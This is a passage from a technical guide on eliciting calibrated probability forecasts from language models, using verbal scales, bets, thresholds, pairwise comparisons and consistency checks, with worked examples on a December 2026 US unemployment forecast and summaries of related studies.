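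US agencies now have such a table. ODNI, the office that oversees them, prescribes seven terms in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven terms, but there are gaps between their ranges. "Unlikely" means about 25% to 35% and "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, so a forecast of 37% or exactly 50% has no term. The guidance recommends words over numbers because a figure such as 55% could make a judgment look more precise than it is.

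Most readers interpret probability words without a table that defines them. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies in which students, physicians, science writers and others gave numbers for 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common and, for equally common events, when its consequences are severe.

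### What seven words cost

Suppose a model picks the right term from the ODNI scale, and the reader takes the midpoint of that term's range as the forecast. If the model's forecasts are spread evenly over a range of width w, the squared difference between forecast and midpoint averages w²/12, and this is added to the expected Brier score.

| Terms | Ranges | Reader's number | Average added to Brier score |
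| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, almost certain | 1–5%, 95–99% | 3%, 97% | 0.0001 |
| Very unlikely, very likely | 5–20%, 80–95% | 12.5%, 87.5% | 0.0019 |
| Unlikely, likely | 20–45%, 55–80% | 32.5%, 67.5% | 0.0052 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 50% | 0.0008 |

For forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, using the seven-term scale raises the Brier score by an average of 0.0033, about 16 times as much as rounding to the nearest 5%. Five equal ranges, like the steps of a simple rating scale, would raise it by the same amount. The seven-term scale does no better because it uses narrow ranges near 0% and 100%, where small differences barely affect the Brier score. It is still too coarse for rare events, with no term for a 0.2% chance.

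These losses assume that the reader knows the scale. A reader using a different table would assign a different number to "unlikely". The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, a survey from Kent's time, found that analysts and policy officials both put the word at 20%.

| Source of the reader's number | Meaning of "unlikely" | Number used | Added to Brier score if the forecast was 35% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
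| ODNI | 20–45% | 32.5% | 0.0006 |
| UK government | About 25–35% | 30% | 0.0025 |
| Kent | About one chance in four | 25% | 0.0100 |
| CIA survey | 20% | 20% | 0.0225 |

All four readers would turn down the 2-to-1 bet on a rate above 4.0%, although the model's 35% forecast is just above the bet's break-even probability of 33.3%.

### The numbers models attach to words

Early comparisons between models and people gave mixed results. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that models gave for 17 expressions with answers from 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but its median differed from theirs by 15 points for "likely" and 10 points for "unlikely". GPT-4's median for "we doubt"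 also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on their 11 expressions one at a time. The prompt asked for a single whole number and defined 0, 50 and 100, because some models had read the scale backwards in preliminary tests. Each model answered ten times per expression.

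On average, the models put the words in the same order as the pooled human norms, and nearly all of them gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for the other words between the extremes. The gap was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but this difference was marginally significant. If a model uses words the way it interprets them, a person who reads "side effects are unlikely" in its answer will infer a lower risk than the model's estimate.

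Petridis and colleagues also added up the numbers for pairs of opposite words. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their numbers would add up to 100. The table shows how far the totals were from 100.

| Pair | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible, certain | −0.07 | −2 |
| Very unlikely, very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| Improbable, probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| Unlikely, likely | −4.29 | −15 |

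Mosteller and Youtz found that "very" or a negative prefix roughly halves a word's distance from the end of the scale. This rule of thumb accounts for most of the gap between 100% and the totals people give for opposite words. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from 100%, then "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%. "Likely" and "unlikely" then add up to 85%, which is 15 points short. Halving again puts "very unlikely" at 7.5%, so "very likely" and "very unlikely" add up to 92.5%, which is 7.5 points short.

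Because of these gaps, two sentences that could describe the same forecast can lead a reader to infer different probabilities. With the same numbers, a reader told that a rate above 4.0% is "unlikely" infers a 15% chance that the rate will be above 4.0%, while a reader told that a rate of 4.0% or less is "likely" infers a 30% chance. For the average model as a reader, the difference would be only about 4 percentage points.

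In a second version, the models also had to give a short reason for each number. Each model's answers to the same question then varied less, but the models differed more from one another, and their numbers were still higher than people's. Asking for a reason also caused some strange failures. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or even 90%. The open model gpt-oss-20b once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%, because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

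### From a number to a word and back

A round-trip test has the same model translate a number into words and back. Petridis and colleagues drew 30 numbers between 0 and 100 and asked each model for the word or short phrase that best described each one as a probability. In a separate query, they asked the same model what number its phrase stood for. They did this five times per number, for a total of 150 trials per model. A model that turns 35 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20 has an error of 15 points.

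A model that ignores the question and always answers 50 has an average error of 25 points. This is a stricter baseline than random guessing, since two numbers picked at random from 0 to 100 are 33.3 points apart on average. A small vocabulary also limits how low the error can go. If a model only ever returns k different numbers, its average error can't be expected to fall below 25/k, the average distance to the nearest of k evenly spaced values. With seven words, the limit is 3.6 points.

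| Model | Different numbers returned | Lower limit (25/k) | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 |
| Qwen-14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
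| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

Twelve of the 19 models had an average error below 9 points, and four did worse than always answering 50. Petridis and colleagues also shuffled each model's answers among its inputs 5,000 times to see how often chance would do as well. Mistral 7B's answers were indistinguishable from chance, and the result for Llama 3 8B was borderline. When given the same number five times, Gemma 4 8B typically used about three different words, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always repeated the same one.

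These errors give a lower bound on the increase in Brier score, because the average squared error is at least the square of the average error. If the starting number were the true probability, the round trip would add at least 0.002 to GPT-5.5's expected score, which is tolerable, and at least 0.043 to Gemma 4 8B's, which is too much.

A small error doesn't mean that people would understand the words. A model that converted 60% to "unlikely" and "unlikely" back to 60% would have no error.

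*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only the first translation, from probabilities to words. It gave nine mostly small models 100 sampled probabilities for an event such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, and had them choose one of seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models generally chose the same term when asked again, but their terms did not follow the size of the probabilities well, even when the prompt stated the most likely value. The score may exaggerate the problem, because it penalized models for leaving terms unused and the most likely values ran only from 5% to 95%. A model that saved "exceptionally unlikely" for rarer events would have lost points.

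### When the model has its own opinion

The number a model gives for a word such as "unlikely" can also depend on whether the model treats the statement as true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) used sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely Sonia thought it was. When nobody could check the statements, 7 of 10 models were closer to the most common human answers than individual people were on average.

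Belem and colleagues then switched to true and false statements of general knowledge. The speaker's word should mean the same whether the statement is true or false. But the six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. Another test with 400 science statements also found a gap of 6 to 17 points for nine of the ten models. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at keeping the speaker's confidence separate from their own.

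Forecasting prompts often include news articles, and a model may interpret the probability words in them to fit its existing view, which could affect its forecast. If an article says that economists consider a rise in unemployment "possible", a model that already doubts this will happen may read the word as a very small chance and take the article as support. Where the economists' actual figure is available, it is better to include it in the prompt.

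The same bias could affect a second model used to turn words into numbers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used Llama 4 Maverick for this and checked its readings on 20 statements about daily life that nobody could verify. This check can't reveal the bias, because the model has no estimate of its own for how likely the statements are to be true. A lookup table avoids the problem because it gives each word the same number whatever the event is.

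### What a fixed table can repair

For all the forecasts that a model expresses with one word, the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (average forecast − reader's number)² + variance of the forecasts.

If a model uses "unlikely" for forecasts spread evenly from 20% to 45%, those forecasts average 32.5%. A reader who takes the word to mean 20% has an average squared error of 0.0208, of which 0.0156 is squared bias and 0.0052 is variance. Using a table that translates "unlikely" as 32.5% removes the bias. The variance remains, because the reader still can't tell which "unlikely" was 22% and which was 44%. A table also can't correct for a model that uses different words for the same probability, since this only increases the variance.

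The right number for a word may depend on the model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of probabilities for 115 expressions from studies of people, then fitted separate numbers for each model to best predict whether its answers were correct. The human table puts "almost certain" at 92% and "very likely" at 85%. The numbers fitted to GPT-4o's answers on science questions were 68% and 36%. On a set of math problems, the human table ranked GPT-4o's right answers above its wrong ones 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with about 60% for the fitted table.

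Some of the fitted numbers can't be taken literally. "Likely" came out at 0%, probably because it appeared in only a few answers, all of them wrong. A forecaster fitting a table to resolved questions would also have trouble with small samples. If a model has called 30 events "unlikely" and about a third of them happened, the standard error of that share is about 9 points. With so little data, the human norm may be the better guess. A fitted table may also fail on a new kind of question, because a model can use "likely" differently for elections and for earnings reports.

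*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model's words may reflect a learned style of communication rather than how uncertain it is. If a model hedges every answer in the same way, a table that converts words to probabilities cannot recover the differences in uncertainty between answers.

### When words are worth asking for

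No published study seems to have asked models for verbal forecasts and scored them against real outcomes. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* comes closest, but it used words only to label the ends of a number scale.

On factual questions, words have sometimes conveyed confidence better than stated numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that words were better calibrated than stated numbers on multiple-choice questions, though token probabilities were better calibrated than both. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), hedges from a model fine-tuned to use them gave better confidence estimates than stated numbers on one set of questions.

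Training seems to matter more than the choice between words and numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's hedges matched how consistently it gave the same answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. When the prompt only asked for hedges, the open model OLMo 2 13B scored 0.58. After fine-tuning it scored 0.78, and a version trained to predict a number scored 0.81. This measure does not depend on whether the answers were right, so a confidently wrong model can score well.

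For forecasts, it makes sense to ask the model directly for a probability and have a program choose the word. The program can then print both, as in "a rate above 4.0% is unlikely (35%)", so the reader doesn't have to guess what "unlikely" means. The program needs a rule for the edges of the ranges, because on the ODNI scale 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

Asking for a word as well can catch gross errors. If a model gives 35% in one conversation and "very likely" in another, it has probably misread the question or turned the scale around in one of them. Words may also be enough when the model is rating the strength of a piece of evidence, a use that a later section covers. A prompt for a word should offer a closed list and define each term:

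> Which term best describes the chance that the US unemployment rate for December 2026 is above 4.0% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release? The rate was 4.0% in November. (Add past data here.)
>
> Almost no chance: 1–5%. Very unlikely: 5–20%. Unlikely: 20–45%. Roughly even chance: 45–55%. Likely: 55–80%. Very likely: 80–95%. Almost certain: 95–99%.
>
> Describe the chance of the event, not your confidence in your answer. End with one line in exactly this form: Term: NAME

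Defining the terms with percentage ranges leaves less room for the model to attach its own meaning to them. The ranges also require the model to estimate a percentage before it can choose a term, so a user who can read a percentage might as well ask for one.

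## Asking for choices: bets, thresholds and comparisons

A choice lets the reader calculate limits on the forecaster's probability without the forecaster having to state it, whereas a verbal label leaves the reader to guess the number.

There are four common kinds of choice. The answers below come from a forecaster who puts the chance of a December rate above 4.0% at 35%.

| Way of asking | Question | Answer | What the answer shows |
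| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet at stated odds | You gain 2 points if the December rate is above 4.0% and lose 1 point if it is not. Do you accept? | Yes | Above 33.3% |
| Bet or lottery | Option A: you gain 1 point if the December rate is above 4.0%. Option B: you gain 1 point if a random whole number from 1 to 100 is 40 or lower. Which do you choose? | B | Below 40% |
| Threshold | Answer "Act" if the probability that the December rate is above 4.0% is at least 33.3%, and "Wait" otherwise. | Act | At least 33.3% |
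| Comparison | Which is more likely: a December rate above 4.0% or one below 4.0%? | Above | More likely than a rate below 4.0%, but no number |

### From a choice to a probability

A bet that gains r points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't breaks even when the event's probability p is 1/(r + 1), because the expected gain, pr − (1 − p), is then zero. To test a threshold t, the user offers a gain of r = 1/t − 1. A threshold of 35%, for example, needs a gain of about 1.86 points.

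The same threshold applies when the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose a shop loses 1 unit if it prepares for a rise in unemployment that doesn't happen, and r units if it fails to prepare for one that does. If the probability of a rise is p, the expected loss is 1 − p from preparing and rp from not preparing, so the shop should prepare when rp is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/(r + 1). On a prediction market, the threshold for buying a share is its price. A share that costs 25 cents and pays $1 if the event happens gains 75 cents or loses 25, so r is 3 and the break-even probability is 25%.

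The lottery question works differently, because both options offer the same prize. If the prize is worth u to the forecaster and the lottery's chance of winning is q, Option A is worth pu and Option B is worth qu. The forecaster should choose A when p is above q, however much they value the prize.

### Narrowing the odds

One bet gives only a limit, but a series of bets can give a probability to any precision. Each new bet has its break-even point in the middle of the range that is still possible:

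| Bet | Points gained if the rate is above 4.0% (1 lost otherwise) | Break-even point | Answer at 35% | Range left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | Decline | 0–50% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 25% | Accept | 25–50% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 37.5% | Decline | 25–37.5% |
| 4 | 2.20 | 31.3% | Accept | 31.3–37.5% |
| 5 | 1.91 | 34.4% | Accept | 34.4–37.5% |
| 6 | 1.78 | 35.9% | Decline | 34.4–35.9% |

The middle of the last range is 35.2%. Getting there took six questions, whereas a direct number takes one.

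This search can't recover from a mistake. If the model wrongly accepts the first bet, every later bet has a break-even point above 50%. If the model then answers correctly, it declines them all, and the search ends at about 51%.

Economists usually avoid the problem with a multiple price list, in which the person sees all the choices in rows and says where they would switch. With a language model, the user can ask about each row in a separate conversation. The model should accept every bet above some level of odds and decline every bet below it, so accepting at 2 to 1 and declining at 4 to 1 reveals an error that the search would miss.

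If the answers vary between runs, the estimate is the break-even probability of the bet the model accepts half the time. How often the model accepts any single bet is not a forecast, because a perfectly consistent forecaster who thinks an event is 35% likely would accept a 2-to-1 bet on it every time.

If the user can see token probabilities, fewer runs may be enough. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that the probabilities a model gives its options when it chooses match, on average, the shares in repeated choices. In their experiment with simulated shoppers, using these probabilities cut computation by a factor of up to 20. If the model reasons before choosing, the user still has to average over several runs, because the reasoning may differ each time.

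### Comparing events

Comparisons are easy to answer and easy to misread. The usual way to combine many of them is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score θ. The probability that a judge picks item i over item j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj)).

In a Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing one event over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) therefore makes the scores add up to zero by convention. Three events with probabilities of 8%, 20% and 35% could produce exactly the same choices as three with probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%.

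Including events with known chances lets the user relate the scores to probabilities. Suppose the user adds a fair coin landing heads (50%) and a card from a full deck being a heart (25%), and sets the coin's score to 0. The heart gets −2.0 and a December rate above 4.0% gets −1.13. The score for a rate above 4.0% falls between the other two, so its implied probability is between 25% and 50%.

Estimating the rate requires an assumption, such as that scores rise linearly with log-odds. The log-odds of 25% are −1.10, so under this assumption the log-odds of the rate are −1.10 × 1.13/2.0 = −0.62, or a rate of 35%.

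With these scores, the model picks the rate over the heart 70% of the time. That 70% measures how consistently the model chooses, not its forecast. A perfectly consistent model would always pick the rate over the heart and the coin over the rate, which would show only that its forecast is between 25% and 50%. To narrow that range, the user needs to add more events with known chances, which turns the comparisons into the lottery question.

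Treating comparison scores as probabilities can seriously distort forecasts. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small model that predicted what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube. The model's probabilities were accurate until the researchers trained it with a Bradley-Terry objective on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulated conditions.

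For example, suppose the unemployment rate has a 50% chance of being 3.9% and a 50% chance of being 4.1%. When 4.0% is compared with 3.9%, it wins if the rate is 4.1%, because it is closer, and loses if the rate is 3.9%. The other two pairs are also evenly split, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three values the same score, and 4.0% gets a probability of one third even though it can't occur. In the robot experiment, a training method that took the judge's rule into account learned from the same comparisons without this distortion.

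A model's comparisons may not form a consistent ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open models compare every pair of items in four sets of 50. Two of the sets were factual, covering the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. The choices contained cycles, where a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and these were too frequent and regular to be random noise around one ranking. The cycles remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

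Some models were much better than others on the factual sets. One ranking described Gemma 4 31B's choices, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices for the half-lives required about four. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of events. Comparing every pair of ten events takes 45 questions, or 90 with each pair in both orders, while asking for their probabilities takes ten.

### The case for choices

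The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based his theory of probability on choices. If a ticket pays $1 when the December rate is above 4.0%, a person's probability for that event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Someone who believes 35% but names 45 cents could end up buying the ticket for 10 cents more than they think it is worth, so they have a reason to be honest. If their prices for related events conflict, a counterparty can profit whatever happens. The arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar measure is based on this idea.

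Experimental economists create such incentives with money. For *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) offered people choices between certain payments and chances of winning $10. They picked one participant in ten to receive a bonus based on that person's choice in a randomly selected row of a price list. Any row could count, so participants had reason to take each one seriously.

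Choices also help check stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can observe a belief directly and that asking about it may change it. Researchers therefore often judge a way of asking by how well the answers predict what people do.

### Risk, order and imaginary stakes

This reasoning assumes that the forecaster cares only about expected points. If the forecaster instead weighs a lost point 1.5 times as heavily as a gained one, they accept the 2-to-1 bet only when 2p > 1.5(1 − p), or p > 42.9%. A forecaster whose probability is 35% would decline, and the user would wrongly conclude that it is below 33.3%. If the user then adjusted the odds to find where the forecaster switches between accepting and declining, they would estimate about 26%.

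The lottery question avoids this error because neither option involves a loss. However, people often prefer known chances to unknown ones, as Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. This preference could make them choose the lottery even when they think the event is slightly more likely than winning the lottery.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were averse to risk, but the estimated strength of the aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. The models had to answer immediately, with a single letter.

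In the study by Fish and colleagues, most of the models could reason before answering, and they often treated small lotteries as arithmetic problems. When offered a choice between a 50% chance of $10 and a certain payment, they tended to choose whichever was worth more on average. Their risk attitudes differed clearly only when the prizes reached $1,000 or more. This made it harder to measure those differences, as the study aimed to do, but it makes it easier to infer a probability from a bet. A capable model should come close to the 1/(r + 1) rule if the stakes are small, it has time to reason and it is told to maximize expected points.

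The order of the options matters too. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments, nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating both labels equally. Six of the seven open models favored the first option. Order rarely changed the choice when one investment was clearly better, but narrowing the odds leads to bets where accepting and declining are almost equally good, so order could affect those choices.

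Asking a question with the options in both orders cancels a constant preference for the first option. Suppose a model picks "above 4.0%" over "below 4.0%" 70% of the time when "above" comes first, and picks "below" 60% of the time when "below" comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first option are 0.85 and 0.41. Half the difference is 0.22, so without the order effect the model would pick "above" 55% of the time. *Who can we trust?* (2026) similarly corrects models' pairwise judgments for position before fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

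The hardest problem is that a model has no use for points or money. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) created a fictional prediction market with its own currency, which a model can't spend either. Yamin and colleagues told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest answers. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the probabilities changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama 4 Scout's changed much more, but that doesn't show that the new answers were more honest.

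Any payoffs in the prompt are therefore instructions rather than incentives, and a model's choices depend on its arithmetic and how well it follows instructions as well as on its forecast. For example, in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), leading models made similar predictions but differed sharply in how disciplined their betting was.

### Bets that contradict the stated probability

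Three studies have compared what models say with what they choose. The most discouraging is *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 Metaculus questions that opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers asked each model for a probability. Separately, they showed it the current market probability and asked how much of $100 it would bet, and on which side.

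The size of a bet can also reveal a probability. The prompt told models to maximize either expected money or the expected logarithm of money. In the logarithmic case, the best bet follows the Kelly criterion. If the market probability m is below the forecaster's probability p, the forecaster should bet a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on Yes. For example, a forecaster at 35% facing a market at 25% should bet $13.33 of $100. Anyone who knows the bet and the market probability can work backwards to 35%.

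A trial with a fair coin showed that most models could do this. With the market at 25% or 75% for heads, GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time. Only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. (Anyone reusing the coin prompt should correct one of its examples. It gives $13.30 as the right bet on No for a trader at 15% facing a market at 25%, but the Kelly criterion gives $40.)

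On the Metaculus questions, each model's bets matched the side its stated confidence favored at most 79% of the time in every condition. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet on the opposite side in most cases. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been.

The design may account for some of this, because only the betting prompt included the market probability, which a sensible forecaster would treat as evidence. But this difference explains only part of the result, since a forecaster who moves from 70% toward a market probability of 45% should still bet on Yes, but bet less.

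Random variation between conversations can't be the main reason either, since models mostly chose the same side under both goals, with a correlation of about 90%. Something in the betting prompt probably pushed them consistently. One candidate is the worked example in the published logarithmic version, in which a trader whose estimate is 10 points above the market bets on Yes.

Pal and colleagues found milder contradictions in other tests. Models could use a search tool if they were unsure of a trivia answer, and they generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate. Confidence was also only moderately related to whether they stood by an answer after a user called it wrong. Asking three small open models for a confidence percentage at the end of their first answer made them more consistent by one measure, so stating a probability may influence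 a later choice in the same conversation.

The researchers also report that a model's calibration was a poor predictor of its consistency. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 to reach statistical significance, so the average correlation of 0.17 doesn't rule out a substantial relationship.

### What choices reveal beyond the number

Yamin and colleagues asked instead whether a model's choice helps predict an event's outcome once its stated probability is known. If that probability contains all the model's information about the event, the choice should not help.

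One study tested four model configurations on 200 cases of each of four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models gave the probability of the condition in one conversation and chose in another whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Using separate conversations matters because stating a belief can change what people do next.

The choices added information beyond the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and problem. Predicting the true diagnosis from the probability and the choice together, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for both GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek R1. For a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.19, a 5% reduction would be about 0.01. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove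 the extra information in the choices.

Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have information that their answers leave out. A simpler explanation may be that each answer is a slightly noisy version of the same judgment. Two answers together would then predict the outcome better than one, just as two thermometers measure temperature better than one.

The researchers also checked whether, as the stated probability of a disease rose, models shifted toward choices that make more sense if the patient has it. Nine of the 16 combinations showed a clear shift, and six had results that were compatible with one but inconclusive. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed. The test doesn't assume how bad each kind of wrong diagnosis is, so it can't detect a model that consistently uses the wrong threshold.

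### How well one number predicts the choices

Smolin and Wilder did test thresholds. They asked 16 questions about each case, three for a probability (as a number, a range and a rating) and 13 for a decision. One decision was open-ended, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The other twelve paired each of the three framings described earlier (threshold, relative cost and bet) with each of four thresholds, 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%, so the bets offered gains of 19, 9, 4 and 2 points. Each of the nine models gave 24,000 answers across the 1,500 cases.

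The researchers assumed that all 16 of a model's answers to a case depended on one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that a higher number made the model more likely to act. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

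The figure of over 90% for the best models, given in the first section, is the share of the other answers' above-chance accuracy that the stated probability achieves when used alone to make the same predictions. For example, if all the other answers together order 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability orders 87%, the stated probability achieves 37 of the 40 points above chance, or 92.5%. Asking a strong model 15 more questions therefore adds little information about its behavior beyond its stated probability.

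The hidden number also shows the threshold a model actually uses, meaning the level of belief at which it acts half the time. This was close to the threshold in the prompt for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and further from it for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the weaker models' reluctance to bet. If so, reasoning first and playing for a few points, as these models did, is not enough to make a weak model risk-neutral. None of the thresholds was above 33.3%, so the study does not show how models treat bets on events more likely than not.

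Another experiment shows why a number and a choice from separate conversations can disagree. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about a case five separate times without giving a number, then gave a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may reach 30% in one conversation and 40% in the next, and accept a 2-to-1 bet only in the second, while following its own estimate correctly both times.

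### How far the three studies agree

In all three studies, the models' stated probabilities explained some of their choices but not all. The studies differ on how far a strong model's choices depart from its stated probabilities.

| | Pal and colleagues | Yamin and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events | Metaculus questions | Medical diagnoses | Kidney disease, Werewolf roles, results of survey experiments |
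| Choices | Side and size of a bet against a market | Diagnose, rule out or defer | Thresholds, costs and bets at fixed odds |
| Strongest models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Gap for these models | Large | Small | Small |

Improvements in the models probably explain part of the difference. The most recent study has the newest models and the closest agreement between numbers and choices. Pal and colleagues also found that models that did better at a task tended to be more consistent.

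The tasks also differed. A patient profile gives the model the same evidence in every conversation, but the Metaculus prompts contained only the question and sometimes a market price, so the model had to recall the relevant facts each time. In the betting task, the model also had to choose a side and a bet size and form an opinion about the market, while in Smolin and Wilder's bets it only had to answer yes or no.

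Only the study with the worst result used open questions about the future, and its models are now old. The good results for newer models come from cases that supply the evidence, so they may not carry over to forecasting. Someone who wants a forecasting model to place bets should test it on questions like the ones it will face, even if its stated probabilities are good.

### Using a choice as a check

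For an actual decision, it is safer to ask the model for a probability and have a program apply the threshold, because the program won't use 43% when the user meant 33.3%. A bet is more useful for checking that the model has understood the question and that its number means what it seems to mean.

The odds should be well away from the model's stated probability, since ordinary variation can change the answer near the break-even point. For a forecast of 35%, a bet at 4 to 1 (break-even 20%) and one at 1 to 1 (break-even 50%) are suitable. Here is the first, for a new conversation:

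> Consider this bet on the US unemployment rate for December 2026, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes it on 8 January 2027. The rate was 4.0% in November. (Add past data here.)
>
> If you accept and the rate is above 4.0%, you gain 4 points. If you accept and the rate is 4.0% or lower, you lose 1 point. If you decline, you gain and lose nothing. Your only aim is the highest expected number of points.
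>
> Think through the evidence first. Then end with one line in exactly this form, choosing one of the two words: Choice: ACCEPT/DECLINE

The prompt gives the net gain and loss because some people read "4 to 1" as including the returned stake, which would move the break-even point from 20% to 25%. A model that gives the event a 35% chance should accept this bet and decline the one at 1 to 1. If it chooses differently on either bet, the user should read the reasoning in both conversations to see whether the model changed its estimate, misread the event or made a mistake with the payoffs.

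## Asking related questions separately or together

A bet can show whether a model acts on its forecast. Questions about related events offer another check, which needs no odds or payoffs. Suppose a model puts the chance of a December rate above 4.0% at 35%. The rules of probability then limit its other answers:

| Check | Related question | Rule | Fits 35% | Breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
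| Negation | 4.0% or lower? | The two add up to 100% | 65% | 70% |
| Rewording | 4.1% or more? | Same probability | 35% | 40% |
| Consequence | Above 4.1%? | No more likely than above 4.0% | 12% | 40% |
| Parts and whole | Exactly 4.1%? 4.2% or higher? | The parts add up to 35% | 23%, 12% | 26%, 17% |
| Conjunction | Above 4.0% in both December and January? | No more likely than December alone | 25% | 40% |
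| Condition | If December is above 4.0%, will January be too? Will both be? | 35% times the first answer equals the second | 70%, 24.5% | 80%, 15% |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks of this kind to language models. It also introduced a common measure for them, based on the profit someone could make by betting against the answers.

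### From incoherence to a guaranteed profit

The idea goes back to de Finetti's tickets. Suppose a model gives 40% to a rate above 4.0% and, in another conversation, 70% to a rate of 4.0% or lower. If it will buy or sell tickets at these prices, each paying $1 if its event happens, someone can sell it one ticket on each event for a total of $1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the seller pays out $1 and keeps 10 cents whatever the rate is. If the two prices added up to 90 cents, the other party would buy both tickets from the model instead. Such a set of bets is traditionally called a Dutch book.

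De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts allows a Dutch book if and only if no probability distribution fits them all. A search for bets that guarantee a profit therefore covers every probability rule that applies to the events, including rules that nobody thought to list.

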